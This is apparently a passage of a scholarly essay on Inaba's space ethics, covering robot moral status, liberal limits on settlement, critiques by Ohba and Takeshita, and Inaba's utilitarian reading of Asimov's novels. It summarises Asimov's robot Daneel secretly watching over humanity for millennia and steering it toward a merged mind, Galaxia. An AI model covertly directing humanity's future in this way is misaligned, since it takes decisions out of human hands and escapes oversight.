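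### Where volunteers would come from

Inaba expects volunteers to be easiest to find in a society where altered humans and artificial persons are already common. Some people there would have changed their bodies for practical reasons and others for fun, extending today's cosmetic surgery. Among so many kinds of people, more would be willing to spend years in deep space. Unusual bodies and robot colleagues would also cause less trouble at home, so space agencies would need to spend less on helping their crews fit in.

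In the 2014 paper, Inaba argues that a government that wants settlers should not set out to create such a society, because doing so gets the priorities backwards. A liberal order cannot plan what sorts of people should exist for the sake of a space programme, although the programme may benefit if that variety arises by itself.

Inaba gives little argument for this. Liberal governments already subsidise research and training to fill jobs they consider important, and a grant for research on radiation resistance hardly threatens anyone's freedom. His objection is much stronger against a state that commissions new persons or pays parents to alter their children, because the people most affected have no say.

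### Robots as working animals

Inaba also doubts that anyone will make artificial persons in large numbers, because people who want a child would rather have or adopt one than order a robot. This is awkward for his argument. Space exploration does not justify making artificial persons, and few people will have another reason to, so the varied society that would supply volunteers might have to consist mostly of altered humans.

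Inaba predicts that most autonomous robots will stay at the level of working animals, unable to represent their owners or answer for a wrong. Such robots would usually be enough for exploration, since he thinks contact with extraterrestrial intelligence is very unlikely. He also mentions altering real animals to work in extreme environments.

Such robots may pose a harder ethical problem than either tools or artificial persons, because modern law divides the world into persons and things. Inaba points out that human societies have always included livestock and cultivated plants, and that thinkers in animal ethics and law are already looking for a category between the two. He expects the ethics of such robots to focus on care and training. It would be a form of virtue ethics, starting from how a good keeper would behave rather than from rights and duties.

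His reason for denying these robots rights in the strict sense is weak. He says a being must be able to bear responsibility to have rights, but infants have rights and bear no responsibility. As Schwitzgebel and Garza note, most rights theorists include infants by appealing to their potential or to the group they belong to. A robot at the level of a sheepdog might not qualify on either ground. But if it could suffer, it would need some protection against a bad keeper, which an ethics of good character does not obviously provide.

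Schwitzgebel and Garza would prefer that designers build either full persons, free to reject their makers' values, or machines that call for much less moral concern. Inaba's robots would mostly fall between these two kinds. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether their advice against building AIs of unclear moral status extends to animal-level ones, because people already disagree so much about what they owe animals.

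In the Kyoto report, Inaba adds that an artificial person might cost as much as raising and educating a human, and he leaves open whether there would be work for it, even in deep space, that justified the cost. The appendix to the 2014 paper ends with the reverse question of what natural persons could still offer.

Trade could continue even if artificial persons did everything better. Suppose an artificial person can design ten engines or nurse ten patients in a week, while a natural person can design one engine or nurse five patients (the figures are not Inaba's). For each patient nursed, the artificial person gives up designing one engine, but the natural person gives up only a fifth of an engine, so both gain if the natural person does the nursing. The principle does not guarantee a good wage, however. If manufacturers can produce more artificial nurses cheaply, pay may fall towards the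 cost of running one, and a natural person might not be able to live on that.

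## How Japanese readers answered and what Inaba argued later

Few published responses to the book are on record. Hirotsugu Ohba reviewed it in two pages in 2018, and Masashi Takeshita commented on it in 2024 while discussing a later volume of Inaba's dialogues. Inaba returned to its subject in his 2023 essay on Isaac Asimov. Japanese space ethics continued to grow. The final report on the research grant that Inaba and Ohba shared names a collected volume, *宇宙倫理学* ("Space Ethics"), as the project's main result and presents it as an overview of the field's central issues. The field's growth does not show how much Inaba's book influenced it.

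Ohba thought the book was well timed. By 2018 companies were building rockets and planning to prospect for resources in space. Mars One, which went bankrupt in 2019, was promising a settlement on Mars, and Breakthrough Starshot proposed to send a probe to Alpha Centauri, about four light-years away. Ohba gave Inaba most credit for extending the reach of applied ethics. People who think about space usually think about the near future and the nearest parts of space, and Inaba went far beyond both. Ohba also found it interesting that Inaba connected space development with artificial intelligence, which others had treated as a separate field.

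Ohba argues that the book is too narrow for an "introduction" and should also have covered some topics closer to everyday life. This is mainly an objection to the title. The criticism of the book's liberalism is more serious. Ohba notes that Inaba reconsiders liberalism in the last chapter. Ohba does not report Inaba's conclusions, so the replies below draw on Inaba's other texts.

### Nations, companies and the freedom to make a hole

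Ohba argues that most liberal states in practice rely on other ideas besides liberalism, chiefly nationalism. These other ideas have driven space programmes, while political liberalism has tended to hold them back. Ohba therefore thinks Inaba should have examined nationalism alongside liberalism.

This objection does little to weaken liberalism as a standard. If a government paid for a colony out of national pride, we could still ask whether the settlers had agreed to go. Inaba's 2014 paper allows for this, since he assumes that people will expand into space of their own free will, through either private or public decisions. The objection does more to weaken his doubts about whether settlement will happen, because they rest largely on the lack of a motive, and national rivalry is a motive that doesn't depend on profit. Inaba does not discuss this motive in the 2014 paper or the 2023 essay.

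The history of the Moon landings partly supports Inaba. Rivalry with the Soviet Union led the United States to land astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, and then the landings stopped. A country can win prestige by arriving first, without supporting a town there for centuries. But a contest to hold territory could last longer, and Inaba would need a separate argument to rule that out.

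Ohba next argues that liberalism limits governments but encourages private activity. Even if liberal states hold back, private citizens who dream of space may go, and Ohba doubts that governments are still the only ones who can afford it. The first settlers might turn their habits into custom and create an order that favours them over later arrivals. That order might even threaten the people who stay on Earth, or the settlers might develop an ethics that clashes with Earth's.

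Inaba does expect some people to pay their own way into space for pleasure, and he says the form of any new state near the Moon would depend on how states on Earth are organized by then. But he does not say how to protect latecomers. They might need little protection among the asteroids, where he sees room for almost any number of colonies, but Ohba's worry is stronger near the Moon, where Inaba expects room to be scarce. The danger to Earth also deserves more attention than Inaba gives it, since anyone able to tow an asteroid to the Moon could presumably aim one at Earth.

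Ohba also suggests that liberalism may be a product of the modern age, with something like a best-before date. On a spaceship, anyone could easily kill many people, or even everyone by making a hole in the hull, so Ohba doubts that the human rights people have on Earth would work there. Sturdier ships might one day allow more freedom, though perhaps not the same freedom people enjoy on Earth.

The example of the hole is easier to answer than Ohba suggests. Liberals do not think freedom includes endangering others, and airline passengers accept strict rules without giving up their rights. The difficulty is enforcement, because if one careless or malicious act can kill a whole town, its rulers always have an excuse to watch everyone all the time.

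In *Ethics in extraterrestrial humanity*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Nina Kojima (2025) accepts something close to this. Kojima expects settlers in a lethal environment to have less liberty and less control over their own bodies. She proposes a "Panopticon on Mars", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can always be seen. Cameras would stream the settlers' lives to audiences on Earth, who would pay for the mission so that teachers and nurses could afford to go. Kojima also intends the streaming to guard against tyranny, because viewers would witness abuses. The settlers' children, unlike the adult volunteers, could not agree to live this way.

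Inaba worries more about abuse of power than about accidents. In the 2014 paper, he warns that forced labour could return at remote outposts. He points out that settlement by force, as in the slave trade, was long the normal pattern, and that most migration has been free only since the nineteenth century. He adds that altering people's bodies in such isolation would be very hard to justify.

This gives Inaba a partial reply to Ohba. If a colony could survive only by abandoning basic rights, nobody should build it by Inaba's liberal standard, and Ohba's objection becomes an argument against settlement. The same reply does not defend Inaba's prediction that liberal ideas will stay influential.

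The same is true of Ohba's last point, about AI. By the time anyone can travel between stars, AI beyond human level may be playing the leading role. Evolutionary ethicists regard human morality as a product of evolution, so beings in a new environment might well develop a different one. Inaba anticipates part of this when he asks what natural persons could still trade with abler artificial ones, but he assumes, without giving a reason, that the stronger party would go on respecting contracts and property.

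### A morality for those who can talk

The book's moral theory might supply such a reason. Takeshita's slides only name the theory, as "Davidson–Heath" moral realism, but the two philosophers' own work suggests what the name means.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can interpret a stranger's words without assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true. If we took nearly all of them to be false, we would have no grounds for thinking we had understood the words. Davidson extended the argument to values, claiming that we can make sense of what other people want only if we find much of it reasonable by our own standards. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that creatures are able to speak and reason partly because they follow shared rules, so no rational being can simply decide to do without morality. Taken together, the two arguments suggest that moral facts depend on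 what any beings who understand one another must have in common.

If that is roughly Inaba's view, he could tell Ohba that settlers or machines would have to share much of our morality for us to converse with them at all. But people who understood each other perfectly well have kept slaves and defended absolute monarchy, so the argument does not show that future minds would accept equal rights.

Takeshita has a different worry, that this looks like an ethics for rational beings who can talk to each other. The worry arose from a dialogue on animal ethics in the 2024 volume between Inaba and the philosopher Koichi Tagami. Takeshita says the two mostly discuss what would follow if animal rights theory or utilitarianism were true, and so asks what Inaba himself thinks. The question bears on Takeshita's own research, which includes measuring bias against animals in language models.

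Inaba's other texts do not settle the question. In the 2014 paper he wants people to treat robots like working animals, with care but without rights in the strict sense. In the 2023 essay he notes that utilitarians count the pleasure and pain of every being that can feel, including some animals and perhaps some machines, but he is exploring utilitarianism there and does not declare himself a utilitarian. A theory based on conversation could still include duties about how to treat animals, but it would have to derive them from the duties that speakers accept among themselves. A dog's pain would then matter because people had reason to agree that it did. Animal ethicists tend to object that the pain is itself the reason to agree.

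Takeshita also asks what to make of the gap between the future AI in the dialogues and the present systems that most AI researchers worry about. The concern with future AI comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sorting the two into short range and middle or long range may not help, because Takeshita doubts that the line is clear. Some people expected superintelligence soon, while most technical researchers, including Takeshita, placed it further off. Rapid advances in AI since 2024 have made the line even harder to draw. This matters for Inaba because his middle range covers centuries of settlement, and machines with something like a human mind could arrive long before people can settle in space.

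### Solaria and the Galactic Empire

The philosopher Masahiro Morioka published Inaba's essay on Asimov in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* (2023). Inaba dates the first draft to January 2019, two months after Ohba's review appeared. He does not mention the review, but he asks whether it would be good for humanity to spread out, apart from whether anyone would want to go. The 2014 paper had barely touched this question.

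Asimov's later novels join his stories about robots to the *Foundation* series, in which humans have settled the whole galaxy. Inaba finds three possible futures in them. Long-lived "spacers" could colonize the galaxy with the help of robots, or short-lived "settlers" could do it without them. The third future is withdrawal, as on the planet Solaria, whose people stay there, keep their numbers constant and let robots run everything for their comfort. In the novels the settlers win and build the Galactic Empire.

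Inaba is less interested than Asimov in the contest between spacers and settlers. Asimov rejects the spacers' way of life because he thinks dependence on robots would make humans decline. But his later robots learn and create, and Inaba argues that it would be no great problem if such robots took the lead from biological humans. Inaba finds the choice between the Empire and Solaria more basic, and notes that Asimov dismisses Solaria with hardly any argument.

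Inaba treats this as a dispute between two kinds of utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness. Average utilitarians judge a society by its happiness per person, so the number of people does not matter in itself. Total utilitarians add up everyone's happiness, so adding happy people makes the world better, all else being equal.

Suppose Solaria has 10,000 people, each with a happiness of 90 on some scale, and a much-reduced Empire has a million people at 60 each (the figures are not Inaba's). An average utilitarian would choose Solaria, because its average is 90 rather than 60, while a total utilitarian would choose the Empire, because its total is 60 million rather than 900,000. Since a very large population needs a lot of room, total utilitarianism seems to favour settling space.

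Both theories have well-known problems that Inaba does not discuss. The total view implies that a billion people with a happiness of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, would be better than either society. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion". The average view implies that the birth of one more Solarian with a happiness of 85 would make things slightly worse, even though the child would have an excellent life and harm nobody. Inaba does mention a third position, the "prior existence" view, which counts only the happiness of people who already exist and so gives no reason to fill a galaxy with new people.

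In Asimov's novels, one advantage of the Empire is that its size makes history predictable. With enough people, individual quirks cancel out, and "psychohistorians" can calculate the future of society much as a physicist calculates the behaviour of a gas. Inaba doubts that this requires a population in the quadrillions. He adds that Solaria, which he reckons has at most ten thousand people, might manage its affairs person by person and not need statistics. Solarians are violently intolerant, and their robots do not count outsiders as human, but Asimov never explains what would be wrong with keeping a community small.

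### Diversity as a reason to expand

Inaba suggests a better argument against Solaria, which is that human flourishing may include a variety of cultures and ways of life as well as population size and comfort. People who spread through space would adapt to many different environments, making their societies and bodies more diverse. Anyone who values diversity for its own sake then has a reason to prefer the Empire.

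A utilitarian who cares only about happiness could reach the same conclusion. Inaba argues that if two societies differ only in size, the larger will produce more art, science and invention, which in the long run will raise both its average and its total happiness. In the example above, if new inventions raised the million people from 60 to 95, the Empire would have the higher average and the higher total.

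This argument works better as a way to reconcile total and average utilitarianism than as a case for the total view, though Inaba says it could be read as one. If the larger society is happier per person, average utilitarians will choose it too, so the argument doesn't refute their theory. The prediction that it will be happier is also uncertain, because inventions help everyone only if people share them, and colonies separated by years of signal delay would share them slowly. Inaba's own demographic argument creates another difficulty, because he expects new wealth in space to raise living standards more than birth rates. If he is right, settlement would bring more variety without many more people.

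Still, the essay counts physical divergence, which Inaba treated as a danger in 2014, in favour of going. He does not withdraw his advice that people who want to remain unaltered should stop at research and mining, but he now gives them a reason to want to be altered.

### Galaxia and the motive for leaving

*Foundation and Earth* (1986), chronologically the last novel in Asimov's series, poses the opposite danger. The robot Daneel has secretly watched over humanity for 20,000 years under a rule that forbids robots to harm humanity as a whole, but he has never been able to settle what "humanity as a whole" means in practice. His solution is to merge everyone into a single mind, Galaxia, so that humanity becomes an actual being whose good a robot can serve. A planet called Gaia has already merged in this way as a trial. Daneel leaves the decision to a man named Trevize, who distrusts Gaia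 and values individuals but chooses Galaxia anyway. He reasons that other galaxies probably have civilizations too, and that a divided humanity would lose a struggle with them.

Inaba takes the utilitarian case for Galaxia seriously before rejecting it. Kantians regard each person as a basic unit whom nobody may dissolve into a larger sum. Parfit, reviving an older empiricist idea, held that a person consists of many small, linked pieces of experience. If so, a group of people could in principle be linked in the same way. Merging them would not have to kill anyone, because every memory and pleasure could continue inside the larger mind.

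Inaba first replies that Trevize's fear is unrealistic, because contact between distant civilizations is very unlikely, and trade or war even more so. Trevize also favours humans over other intelligent beings merely because they are human, which Inaba compares to the chauvinism of the spacers and Solarians. A consistent utilitarian would care about the aliens' happiness too. Inaba thinks a utilitarian can reject Galaxia without appealing to Kant, because a merged humanity would lose the diversity that helps produce happiness.

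This last reply depends on the claim that a mind which thinks as one would stop producing new differences. Inaba needs this claim because a merged mind that kept the contents of all its members would begin with as much variety as they had. The claim is plausible, since people who disagree often do so because they have lived apart, but he does not argue for it.

A signal could reach the far side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, but it would need about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, too long for a galaxy-wide mind to sustain a coherent thought. Inaba concludes that minds could merge only on the scale of a planet, and that a Gaia with no prospect of growing into Galaxia would differ little from Solaria. The choice is therefore between one closely integrated world and a loose network of communities, each largely on its own.

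This leads Inaba back to the doubt he attributes to the 2016 book, that hardly anyone would give up a densely connected society to live in space. He now allows an exception if an integrated society becomes totalitarian and crushes individuality and cultural difference, perhaps with good intentions. Some people might leave because this had happened, or because they took the risk seriously. For them, the signal delay that had seemed a drawback of settlement would be part of its appeal.

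In 2014 Inaba had already allowed that a few communities might prefer isolation. The essay adds a reason that could appeal to far more people, the fear of a future tyranny. This reason also fits the limits he had set earlier, since leaving early is a kind of insurance against a distant disaster. People who waited until the tyranny arrived might not be allowed to leave.

The new motive doesn't make a colony cheaper or space safer for unaltered bodies, so a weaker form of Inaba's scepticism still holds. Ohba's ship raises a further difficulty, because people who left Earth to escape supervision would live in a habitat where everyone's life depended on the same hull and air supply, which would make the case for supervision stronger than on Earth. A network of such colonies might preserve many different ways of life while leaving each settler with little choice among them. Individual freedom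 would also require settlers to be able to move between colonies, but the distances that protected the colonies from Earth would make that hard.
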